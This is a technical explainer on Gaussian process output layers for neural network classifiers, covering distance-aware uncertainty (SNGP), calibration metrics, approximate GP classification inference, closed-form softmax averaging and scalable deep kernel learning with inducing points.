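# Gaussian process output layers on neural network classifiers: uncertainty, calibration and scaling

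## What does a Gaussian process add to a neural network classifier?

A Gaussian process output layer replaces the last layer of a neural network classifier. The usual last layer gives each class a single score. A Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions, gives each class a score and a variance, and the variance grows as an input moves away from the training examples. The best-known classifier of this kind is the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), from a group at Google. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) describes it at length.

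The variance is useful because a classifier returns an answer for any input. A chatbot that sorts weather questions into categories will also put a mortgage question into one of them. If the probabilities for the mortgage question look like those for a real weather question, the software using the classifier has no basis for withholding the answer or passing the question to a person.

### Why a linear output layer is confident far from the data

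A neural network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, h, is every layer but the last, and turns an input x into an embedding h(x), a vector of d numbers. The output layer turns the embedding into C logits, one raw score per class. In an ordinary network this layer is linear, so the logit for class c is the inner product of h(x) with a weight vector w_c, usually plus a constant. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives C probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

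Without the constant term, multiplying the embedding by a number s multiplies every logit by s. With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67. Tripling the embedding raises the confidence to 0.95, and multiplying the embedding by ten raises it above 0.9999. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) study the same scaling of logits for another purpose and prove that the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) falls as the multiplier grows. In the limit, the top class has probability 1, provided no other class ties with it.

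This arithmetic bases confidence on how far an embedding lies from the boundaries between classes, without reference to the training data. A point far beyond a boundary therefore gets a near-certain label even if no training example lies close to it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the same thing happens when the raw input moves outward. Their proof covers networks with ReLU hidden units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions and are linear within each. An input that moves outward along a straight line from the origin eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on the logits change linearly, and for almost every direction the confidence tends to 1, as long as no two classes have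 identical slopes in that region. The theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum.

By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that if each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples, the class probabilities are nearly equal beyond a certain distance from all the examples. The mean of a GP with the most common kernel has exactly this form.

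### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually zero everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x′) define it completely. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, and so determines how much an observation at one point reveals about the other. The standard choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

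k(x, x′) = a² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The kernel variance a² sets how far the function typically is from zero before conditioning on any data. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation decreases with distance.

Suppose there are N training examples, each with a numerical target equal to the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write y for the vector of targets, K for the N × N matrix of kernel values between training examples, and k* for the N kernel values between a new point x* and the training examples. The function's value at x* then has a Gaussian distribution with

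mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

These formulas are exact, but the time needed to solve them grows with the cube of N. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centered on each training example. The variance is the prior variance minus the part that the training data explain. Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance depends on the positions of the training examples but not on their targets y.

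A single training example illustrates the behaviour. Suppose its target is 1, a² and ℓ are both 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. At distance r from the example, the kernel value is exp(−r²/2) and the posterior variance is 1 − exp(−r²)/1.1.

| Distance from the example | Kernel value | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
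| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

Away from the example the mean falls back to 0 while the variance climbs back to 1. In a classifier with one GP per class, all C logits therefore drift towards the same value, and the softmax drifts towards 1/C for every class. (Class labels are categories and not numbers with Gaussian noise, so a GP classifier has to approximate what regression gives exactly.)

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six methods on synthetic data with two input dimensions, two classes and known true class probabilities. Most of the data lay within a radius of about 30, where all six methods gave reasonably accurate probabilities. The methods differed on test points much farther out, at radii of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. At those points, with few exceptions, an ensemble of ReLU networks and a ReLU network with dropout put the probability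 of one class near 1, with an estimated uncertainty near 0. The GP classifier put it near 0.5, with high uncertainty.

A GP works very well on two-dimensional inputs. A 32 by 32 colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and a GP applied directly to the pixels tends to generalise poorly. The RBF kernel compares two inputs only by the distance between them, and distance between raw inputs is a bad guide to content. Shifting a picture of a cat sideways by a few pixels puts it far from the original, even though it shows the same cat. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but changes the input very little. A fixed kernel cannot adapt to the underlying structure of the data, so a GP would need impractically many examples to cover the input space.

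So the GP operates on the network's embeddings instead. The network learns to place inputs of the same class close together, and the GP measures distances between their embeddings. But if the network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same embedding, a failure known as feature collapse, the GP's variance stays low even where it should be high.

### Ambiguous labels and missing data

A classifier's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, give the example of sensor noise, which persists no matter how many measurements are collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the model, and more data reduces it.

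The GP variance measures epistemic uncertainty. If a handwritten digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, and the training set is full of similar digits with both labels, the logits for 4 and 9 are close together, each with a small variance, and the classifier rightly splits its probability between them. A letter from an unfamiliar alphabet may produce an equally even split, but with large variances. Softmax probabilities alone may not distinguish the two cases.

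Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its features. For example, a sharper scan might settle whether the digit is a 4.

The variance also depends on a kernel that someone has to choose or fit. When Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, so that both labels were equally likely, the GP's probabilities correctly stayed near 0.5. But as the amount of data grew, the fitting procedure shrank the kernel variance a² towards zero. The GP's variance approaches a² far from the data and never exceeds it, so the reported uncertainty fell to nearly zero everywhere, including where there was no data.

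*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more general objection that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. A model could therefore estimate its epistemic uncertainty perfectly and still fail to flag an unfamiliar input. I think the objection is logically right, though how much it matters depends on the model.

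In the one-example GP above, the variance at distance 3 would stay above 0.999 even with a thousand copies of that example. A model with a fixed, modest number of weights is less able to keep its variance high far from the data.

### The argument for distance awareness

Liu and colleagues call the desired property distance awareness, meaning that some summary of the model's uncertainty should rise with the distance between an input and the training data. They begin their argument for it with a decision problem.

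All possible inputs fall either in a familiar region, from which the training data come, or outside it. Each prediction is scored with a loss that is smallest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, such as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The model can learn the true probabilities in the familiar region. The data carry no information outside it, and if one assumes nothing about the labels there, the cautious choice is to minimise the worst possible loss.

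With ten classes, suppose the model puts 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others. If the favoured class is correct the loss is 0.09, but if any other class is correct it is 4.61. A uniform prediction, 0.1 for each class, costs 2.30 whatever the truth. Any departure from uniform pushes some class below 0.1, and the worst case gets worse. Liu and colleagues prove the same for a broad family of losses, and the best overall prediction is then a blend:

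p(y | x) = P(x is familiar) × learned prediction + P(x is unfamiliar) × 1/C

To use this formula, a model must estimate how likely x is to be familiar. Distance is a natural way to judge familiarity, but the case for using it is less rigorous than the theorem, because a model could instead estimate how densely the training data fill each part of the embedding space. Posterior Network, one of the methods that *probly* (2026) describes, uses density in this way. It assigns almost no evidence to an input far from the dense region of every class and makes a near-uniform prediction for it.

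Another complication is that the formal definition measures distance to the training data as an average over all the examples. If two training examples lie at 0 and 10 on a line, the points 0 and 5 both have an average distance of 5, but a GP with a length scale of 1 has a variance of about 0.09 at 0 and almost 1 at 5. With an RBF kernel, the variance depends on closeness to nearby examples, which is surely the more useful quantity.

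The worst-case argument makes two strong assumptions: that labels outside the familiar region may be as unfavourable as possible, and that every mistake is serious, as when a model confuses two cancers that need entirely different treatments. Neither holds when a classifier trained to recognise trucks is shown a pickup truck. "Truck" is a sensible guess there, and a uniform prediction discards it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this case. They also grant that distance from the decision boundary is a suitable measure for finding ambiguous examples if test inputs come from the same source as the training data. Distance from the data is worth using when test inputs may differ from the training data and confident errors are harmful.

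SNGP shows the property on toy problems. Liu and colleagues trained several models on two-dimensional data with 500 points per class, and found that ensembles and dropout were uncertain only near the decision boundary, while SNGP's uncertainty surface resembled that of an exact GP. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reports a similar result for SNGP on three Gaussian clusters. It also finds the property in two methods that do not change how the network is trained, so a GP output layer is not the only way to get it.

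### Measuring uncertainty

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

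ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.95, of which 85 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps over all predictions, is 0.05. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

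A more serious weakness of ECE is that it doesn't measure how well a classifier distinguishes between classes. If 70 per cent of inputs belong to class A and 30 per cent to class B, a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts A with probability 0.7 is right 70 per cent of the time, so its ECE is zero. A classifier that assigns probability 0.95 to its chosen class and is right 95 per cent of the time also has an ECE of zero, but is far more useful.

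Negative log-likelihood (NLL) distinguishes the two classifiers. It is the negative log of the probability assigned to the true class, averaged over examples, and is 0.61 for the first classifier and 0.20 for the second. Its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true class probabilities. NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a lower value does not by itself show which of them improved.

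Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a source or class absent from training. The usual measure of how well uncertainty scores separate them from familiar inputs is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.7, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so even a high value does not provide a threshold for rejecting inputs. It can also change considerably with a different pair of familiar and OOD datasets.

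### Rival methods and benchmark datasets

Temperature scaling, the least computationally demanding alternative to a GP output layer, divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. This preserves the order of the classes, so accuracy doesn't change. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used it in 2017 to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives a reason to apply it before comparing models, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. But temperature scaling uses the same number for all inputs, so it cannot single out unfamiliar ones, and in the theorem of Hein and colleagues the confidence still tends to 1 at any fixed temperature.

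Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network several times at test time, switching off random units on each run, and averages the predictions. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different starting points. Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates, but an ensemble of ten requires ten training runs and ten passes per prediction. If every member is confident on inputs far from the training data, the average is confident there too.

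Most published comparisons use a handful of datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively. SVHN contains images of the same size showing house numbers from Google Street View. The 2012 version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C are corrupted versions that add distortions such as noise and blur to the test images but keep the labels. CLINC contains text requests to a digital assistant, with 150 kinds of request and additional sentences that fit none of them.

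For a network trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN is the far out-of-distribution (OOD) test and CIFAR-100 is the near one. The near test is harder, and CIFAR-100 includes a pickup truck class.

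## How do uncertain class scores become class probabilities?

A GP classifier has one GP function per class, and the values of these functions are its logits. It has to approximate two calculations. The first is finding the posterior, the distribution of the logits given the training labels. The second is averaging the softmax over that distribution to get class probabilities for a new input.

### Why the posterior stops being Gaussian

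Bayes' rule multiplies a prior over functions by a likelihood, the probability of the observed labels under each function. In regression, both are Gaussian in the function values, so their product is too. In classification, the softmax likelihood is not Gaussian in the logits. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that in the two-class case the prior is the same as in regression, but the different likelihood leaves the posterior with no closed form.

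A single training example shows the effect. With two classes, one logit a is enough, and sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) gives the probability of class 1. If the prior for a has mean 0 and variance 1, and the example belongs to class 1, the posterior is proportional to exp(−a²/2) × sigmoid(a). The sigmoid makes strongly negative values of a unlikely but is almost flat between 5 and 10, so the posterior is lopsided, with mean 0.41 and variance 0.83. In the earlier regression example, one observation cut the variance from 1 to 0.09. A label carries much less information because it only indicates which side of the boundary the example probably lies on.

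### The Laplace approximation and variational inference

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The curvature of the log posterior at the peak sets the spread. In the example above, the peak is at 0.40 and the approximate variance is 0.81, both close to the exact mean and variance. With a prior variance of 100, the approximation is much worse. It has a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 24, while the exact values are 7.9 and 38. A broad prior makes the posterior more lopsided, so a Gaussian fitted at the peak matches the rest of it less closely.

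With several classes, the labels alone cannot determine the logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. *TACC* (2026), which concerns causal models built from GPs, shows that the GP prior removes this ambiguity and gives the posterior a well-defined peak. Its experiments take a shortcut by fitting a separate two-class model for each of the C classes against the rest, then rescaling the C probabilities to add up to 1.

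No formula gives the location of the peak, so the computer has to search for it. With an exact GP, each step of the search takes about as much computation as a full GP regression. SNGP reduces this computation by applying the Laplace approximation to the weights of R random features that approximate the GP.

Variational inference also uses a Gaussian, but fits its mean and covariance to the posterior as a whole. It does this by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all functions. On large datasets, practitioners combine it with inducing points, M points that stand in for all N training examples.

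The bound contains the average log probability of each label under the fitted Gaussian. With two classes, this is a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate quickly. Galy-Fajou, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate*, point out that the softmax for C classes depends on all C logits together, so the integral has C dimensions. Sampling can estimate it, but makes training noisy and slow.

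An earlier solution, the robust-max likelihood, gives nearly all the probability to the class with the largest function value, however small its lead. This simplifies the integrals but ignores how close the other classes came. When Galy-Fajou and colleagues tried it on three overlapping classes, almost every predicted probability was near 0 or 1, and calibration was poor.

### A softmax with closed-form updates

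Galy-Fajou and colleagues keep variational inference but replace the exponentials in the softmax with sigmoids. With f_c for the function value of class c, their logistic-softmax is

p(class k) = sigmoid(f_k) / Σ sigmoid(f_c)

where the sum runs over all classes. This change lets them add three sets of auxiliary random variables that make the problem tractable:

- A Gamma variable for each example turns the division by the sum into a product with one factor per class.
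- Poisson variables turn each factor into a power of a sigmoid. This step works only because a sigmoid never exceeds 1, which rules out the exponentials of the ordinary softmax.
- Pólya-Gamma variables, from a family of distributions suited to logistic models, turn each power of a sigmoid into a Gaussian function of the logit.

Given the auxiliary variables, the posterior for each class's function is exactly Gaussian. The algorithm alternates between updating the auxiliary variables and updating the functions, and every update has a formula. The remaining approximation is to treat the auxiliary variables and the functions as independent. An update takes time proportional to CM³, and using a random subset of the classes at each step removes the factor C.

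On a small wine dataset, Galy-Fajou and colleagues compared the result with Gibbs sampling, a slow method whose samples eventually come from the exact posterior. Accuracy was 0.96, against 0.98 for Gibbs sampling, and the fitted variances were slightly too small. Variational inference without the auxiliary variables had the same accuracy and similar errors, so the auxiliary variables added little error. On synthetic data, the logistic-softmax was about as well calibrated as the ordinary softmax.

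The larger tests used five datasets with 58,000 to 581,000 examples. The method was about ten times faster than a robust-max classifier, and 10 to 100 times faster than one trained by expectation propagation, another iterative approximation. The slowest method had a slightly better negative log-likelihood (NLL) on most of the datasets.

### Turning labels into regression targets

A more direct approach is to run GP regression on the labels, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training is fast, but the predictions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and they need a separate calibration step. Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, transform the labels first, so that a Gaussian noise model fits them better.

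They start from the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities with one positive parameter α per class. For each training example, α is 1 + ε for the labelled class and ε for every other class, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. A draw from a Dirichlet is equivalent to drawing one Gamma variable per class and dividing each by their sum. Milios and colleagues replace every Gamma variable with a log-normal variable of the same mean and variance. The logarithm of a log-normal variable is Gaussian, so each class now has a numerical target with Gaussian noise:

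noise variance = log(1 + 1/α)

target = log α − (noise variance)/2

With ε = 0.01, the labelled class gets a target of −0.33 with noise variance 0.69, and every other class gets −6.91 with noise variance 4.62. The regression formulas then apply to each class separately, without searching for a peak or optimising a bound. Applying the softmax to the C functions gives the class probabilities. The approximation comes from the log-normal step, which is least accurate for small α, and therefore for the classes other than the labelled one. Because the noise differs between labelled and unlabelled classes, the GP variance now depends on the labels as well as on the positions of the training examples.

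Milios and colleagues tested the method on nine tabular datasets with 2 to 26 classes and between 10,980 and 4 million training examples. It was well calibrated without further adjustment. Its overall performance tended to fall between regression on raw labels and variational GP classification, and it ran orders of magnitude faster than the variational classifier. On three datasets, they used some of the saved time to add more inducing points, and the error rate dropped below the variational classifier's, still with a fraction of the computation.

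One weakness of the method is that no single ε suits every dataset, and the chosen values ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. The marginal likelihood can't be used to choose ε, because a larger ε moves the targets closer together and makes them easier to fit whether or not classification improves. Milios and colleagues used the NLL on the training data instead. The second weakness they found is that the predicted probabilities had a narrower spread than those of the variational classifier, even though the averages were well calibrated. Good calibration on familiar test data therefore doesn't show that the variance is large enough to flag unfamiliar inputs.

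Both papers apply GPs to raw features or pixels, so their results are about inference, not networks with a GP output layer.

### Averaging the softmax

All of these methods give a new input a Gaussian distribution over its logits. The class probabilities are the average of the softmax (or its replacement) over that Gaussian. Monte Carlo sampling estimates the average by drawing, say, 100 sets of logits, applying the softmax to each and averaging the results. This takes fairly little compute with a GP output layer, because only the logits are random and the network computes the embedding once.

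The mean-field formula avoids sampling altogether:

probabilities = softmax(logits / √(1 + λ × variance)), with λ = π/8

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, derive it from the two-class case. The sigmoid closely resembles Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the average of Φ over a Gaussian has an exact formula. Matching the slopes of the two curves at zero gives sigmoid(a) ≈ Φ(√(π/8) × a), which is where π/8 comes from. For a logit with mean μ and variance v, this leads to

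average of sigmoid(a) ≈ sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

For more than two classes, Lu and colleagues rewrite the softmax in terms of sigmoids of the differences between pairs of logits. They then average each sigmoid separately, ignoring interactions between them. The simplest version, shown above, also ignores the variance of every logit except that of the class whose probability is being computed.

Take mean logits of 4, 1 and 0, with the same variance for all three classes:

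| Variance | Logits divided by | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The formula is only approximate. If the three logits vary independently with variance 10, the true average for class 1 is about 0.64, so the formula's 0.70 is somewhat overconfident. Another version from Lu and colleagues includes the variances of both logits in each pair and gives 0.62. When all classes share one variance, this is the same as doubling the variance in the simple formula. Such a constant factor matters little for SNGP, because Liu and colleagues choose the kernel variance by minimising the NLL on held-out data, which can compensate for it.

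### A separate temperature for each input

When all classes share one variance, the mean-field formula divides all of an input's logits by the same number. Like temperature scaling, this cannot change the predicted class, but it gives each input its own temperature. If two inputs both have logits 4, 1 and 0, the one close to the training data might get a confidence of 0.94 and the one far from it 0.70. If such a model is more accurate than an ordinary network, the improvement must come from how it was trained rather than from the variance.

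Using a separate variance for each class can change the prediction. Suppose the logits are 2, 1.9 and −5, with a variance of 100 for class 1 and 0 for class 2. Before rescaling, the formula gives class 1 a probability of 0.43 and class 2 a probability of 0.47, so the prediction is class 2, whose score is slightly lower but certain.

Lu and colleagues tested the formula with a Gaussian over a network's last-layer weights, built from the same curvature that the Laplace approximation uses. On ImageNet its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.93 per cent, compared with 2.09 for temperature scaling and 3.10 for an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 1.49, 3.13 and 2.00 per cent. The formula barely improved on temperature scaling in NLL (0.91 against 0.92 on both datasets), and the ensemble did better than either. The formula also had an advantage in the comparison, because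 Lu and colleagues tuned two numbers for it on held-out data (the width of the Gaussian and an overall temperature), while temperature scaling has only one.

They also compared the formula with sampling, using a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on images of letters. The AUROC was 0.969 with the formula and 0.962 with 500 samples. They suggest that sampling needed many more draws to converge. However, a better detection score doesn't show that the formula is close to the true average, which they couldn't compute. For SNGP, Liu and colleagues found that sampling and the formula performed similarly.

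### Replacing the softmax

In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) argue that the softmax is the wrong function to combine with Gaussian logits. Sampling is noisy, and the computation needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of classes. Sampling also adds computation to every prediction, when computing power may be scarcer than in training. The mean-field formula takes little computation but has no guarantee of accuracy.

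The top and bottom of the softmax fraction can each be averaged exactly, because the exponential of a Gaussian logit with mean μ and variance v has average exp(μ + v/2). The ratio of these averages makes a class more probable the more uncertain its logit is, and a variance shared by all classes cancels out. SNGP uses the same variance for every class, so the result would be the ordinary softmax, as if the variance were zero.

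Mucsányi and colleagues therefore apply either Φ or the sigmoid to each logit before dividing by the sum. The version with Φ, which they call normCDF, gives

p(class c) ≈ Φ(μ_c / √(1 + v_c)) / Σ Φ(μ_k / √(1 + v_k))

where the sum runs over all classes k. Each term is an exact average, and the approximation is to use a ratio of averages in place of the average of a ratio. The sigmoid version uses π/8 as before. It is the same function as the logistic-softmax of Galy-Fajou and colleagues, who still relied on sampling for their predictions. With mean logits of 4, −3 and −4, the sigmoid version gives the top class 0.94 at variance 0 and 0.71 at variance 10, much like the mean-field formula in the earlier example.

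The ratio of averages is exact if the sum of the class outputs is constant. For the sigmoid version, Mucsányi and colleagues prove an error bound with two parts. The first comes from the π/8 approximation and does not grow with the number of classes. The second shrinks to zero along with the variance of the sum. The guarantee is weakest for unfamiliar inputs, which matter most, because their logits can all have large variances and the sum can then vary too.

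The new functions also allow training with a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Mucsányi and colleagues tested the functions and this loss together with three sources of Gaussian logits: SNGP, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and heteroscedastic classifiers (HET), in which the network outputs the variances directly. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with five runs of each model. The table gives the NLL for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet.

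| Dataset | Source of Gaussian logits | Softmax | NormCDF | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 0.972 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | HET | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| ImageNet | GP layer | 0.867 | 0.770 | 0.812 |
| ImageNet | HET | 0.871 | 0.791 | 0.882 |
| ImageNet | Laplace | 0.820 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

NormCDF beats the softmax in all six rows. The largest gain is for the GP layer on ImageNet, where accuracy also rises from 78.9 to 80.7 per cent. The sigmoid is worse than the softmax in three rows, though the error bars overlap each time. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend replacing the softmax with either function, but normCDF is the better choice based on these figures.

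Part of the improvement may come from the training loss. In ResNet-50 networks (a standard convolutional design) without Gaussian logits, the NLL on ImageNet was 0.937 with the softmax, 0.935 with normCDF and 0.915 with the sigmoid. Changing the loss alone helped noticeably with the sigmoid but hardly at all with normCDF.

Mucsányi and colleagues checked each formula against the average of 10,000 samples from the same model on ImageNet. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.006 for both normCDF and the sigmoid, and 0.033 for the mean-field formula. The mean-field error is larger but still small, and it had little effect on calibration in their CIFAR-10 test. There, a softmax network with a Laplace approximation had an ECE of 1.21 per cent with the mean-field formula and 1.02 per cent with 1,000 samples, a difference within the error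 bars.

Probabilities closer to the true average can also be less well calibrated. For the sigmoid network with a Laplace approximation on ImageNet, the closed-form probabilities had an ECE of 1.01 per cent, while 1,000 samples gave 1.53 per cent. Sampling converges to the exact average, so the formula's error must have happened to improve calibration.

Sampling need not add much to the running time. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and batches of 256 images, 100 samples added 0.95 per cent and 1,000 samples added 8 per cent, while the mean-field formula added 0.03 per cent. The relative overhead is larger for small networks. On a 10-class ResNet-26, even a single sample added about 10 per cent for most batch sizes. These timings assume that the logits vary independently. If the model also tracks correlations between classes, sampling requires a matrix factorisation, and the computation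 this takes grows with the cube of the number of classes.

The closed-form method ignores such correlations, which Mucsányi and colleagues name as its main limitation. If a model is unsure whether a photograph shows a dog, the logits for all dog breeds should rise or fall together. The formula uses only the variance of each logit, so it gives the same probabilities whether or not the logits move together.

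## How does deep kernel learning train on large datasets?

Deep kernel learning jointly trains a neural network and a GP that takes the network's embeddings as input. An exact GP compares every pair of the N training examples, so its memory grows with N² and its computing time with N³. On large datasets, deep kernel learning has to replace the N examples inside the GP with something smaller.

### The cost of an exact GP

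The kernel matrix K has one entry for each pair of training examples. At 4 bytes an entry, it takes 10 GB for CIFAR's 50,000 training images and about 6.6 TB for ImageNet's 1.28 million. A single large graphics processor (GPU) can hold the CIFAR matrix but not the ImageNet one.

The regression formulas also need the inverse of K + σ²I. The standard method, Cholesky decomposition, factors the matrix into a triangular matrix and its transpose in about N³/3 arithmetic operations. At 10 trillion operations per second, this takes about 4 seconds for CIFAR and 19 hours for ImageNet.

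The calculation has to be repeated at every training step, because each step changes the network's weights, which moves all the embeddings and changes every entry of K. A thousand steps would take more than an hour on CIFAR, at four seconds each, and more than two years on ImageNet. Prediction is also slow, because computing the variance for one new input takes about N² operations.

### The deep kernel

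Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, apply an ordinary kernel k, such as the RBF kernel, to the outputs of a network h:

deep kernel(x, x′) = k(h(x), h(x′))

The network's weights become parameters of the kernel, alongside the kernel variance and length scale, and training adjusts all of them to maximise the log marginal likelihood. For regression this is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (N/2) log 2π

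The first term of the log marginal likelihood rewards kernels that fit the targets. The second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit many other sets of targets equally well. Maximising their sum can still overfit because the network has millions of weights to adjust. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the marginal likelihood through the kernel matrix K and the embeddings to the weights.

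Earlier researchers had joined GPs to deep belief networks in 2008 and feedforward networks in 2014, but their models could handle only a few thousand examples. In 2015, Wilson and colleagues approximated K with a grid, which let their model handle 2 million. On a protein dataset with 45,730 examples, their model had a root-mean-square error of 0.46 and took 155 seconds to run, compared with 0.49 and 143 seconds for a plain network. Their method covered only regression and couldn't train on minibatches (small random batches of examples). A 2016 successor, stochastic variational deep kernel learning (SV-DKL), added classification and minibatches by combining the grid with inducing points.

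### Inducing points

Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence (2013), in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data*, showed how to use minibatches to fit the M inducing points that replace the training examples, and Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014), in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification*, developed the method for classifiers. For a single GP function f, the steps are:

1. Choose M positions in the embedding space, and let u be the unknown values of f there. Under the GP prior, u is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K_M, the M × M matrix of kernel values between the inducing points.
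2. Approximate the posterior for u by a Gaussian q(u) with mean m and covariance S.
3. Use q(u) to predict f at any input x. If k is the vector of kernel values between x and the inducing points, f(x) has mean kᵀK_M⁻¹m and variance k(x, x) − kᵀK_M⁻¹k + kᵀK_M⁻¹SK_M⁻¹k.
4. Adjust m, S, the positions, the kernel parameters and the network's weights to raise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

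The first two terms of the variance are the uncertainty that would remain if u were known exactly. The last term adds the uncertainty about u. For example, with one inducing point at 0, m = 0.91, S = 0.09, and an RBF kernel with a² and ℓ both 1, the mean and variance at every distance match those of the earlier GP with a single training example at 0. If a thousand noisy examples all lay at 0, one inducing point could still summarise them, with a smaller S.

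The lower bound is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = Σ E[log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ))] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

The sum over the N training examples rewards fitting the data. Each of its terms is an expected log-likelihood, the log probability of the correct label averaged over the Gaussian for f(xᵢ). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how much q(u) differs from the prior p(u) and discourages the model from shrinking its variance without evidence.

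The ELBO allows training on minibatches because each term in its sum depends on only one example. Adding up the terms for a random batch of B examples and multiplying by N/B gives an unbiased estimate of the whole sum. The exact marginal likelihood can't be split up this way because its log determinant depends on all the examples jointly.

One training step takes time proportional to BM² + M³ (Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2020, *Variational Orthogonal Features*). The BM² term comes from computing variances for the batch, and the M³ term from factoring K_M. With B = 128 examples and M = 512 inducing points, BM² is about 34 million and M³ is about 134 million, so factoring K_M accounts for most of this work. The dataset size N affects only the number of steps in a pass through the data. A step stores about M² + BM numbers, whereas older inducing-point methods without minibatches stored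 NM numbers, or 2.6 GB for ImageNet with 512 points.

### What a small M loses

The approximation can be exact if M equals N and the inducing points sit on the training examples, but then it saves no computation. With fewer points, the GP can ignore whole regions of the data. Suppose the training examples form two clusters, at 0 and 5, and the only inducing point is at 0. With a length scale of 1, the kernel value between the inducing point and the second cluster is about 0.000004. The GP's prediction at 5 has mean 0 and variance 1, as it would without the second cluster.

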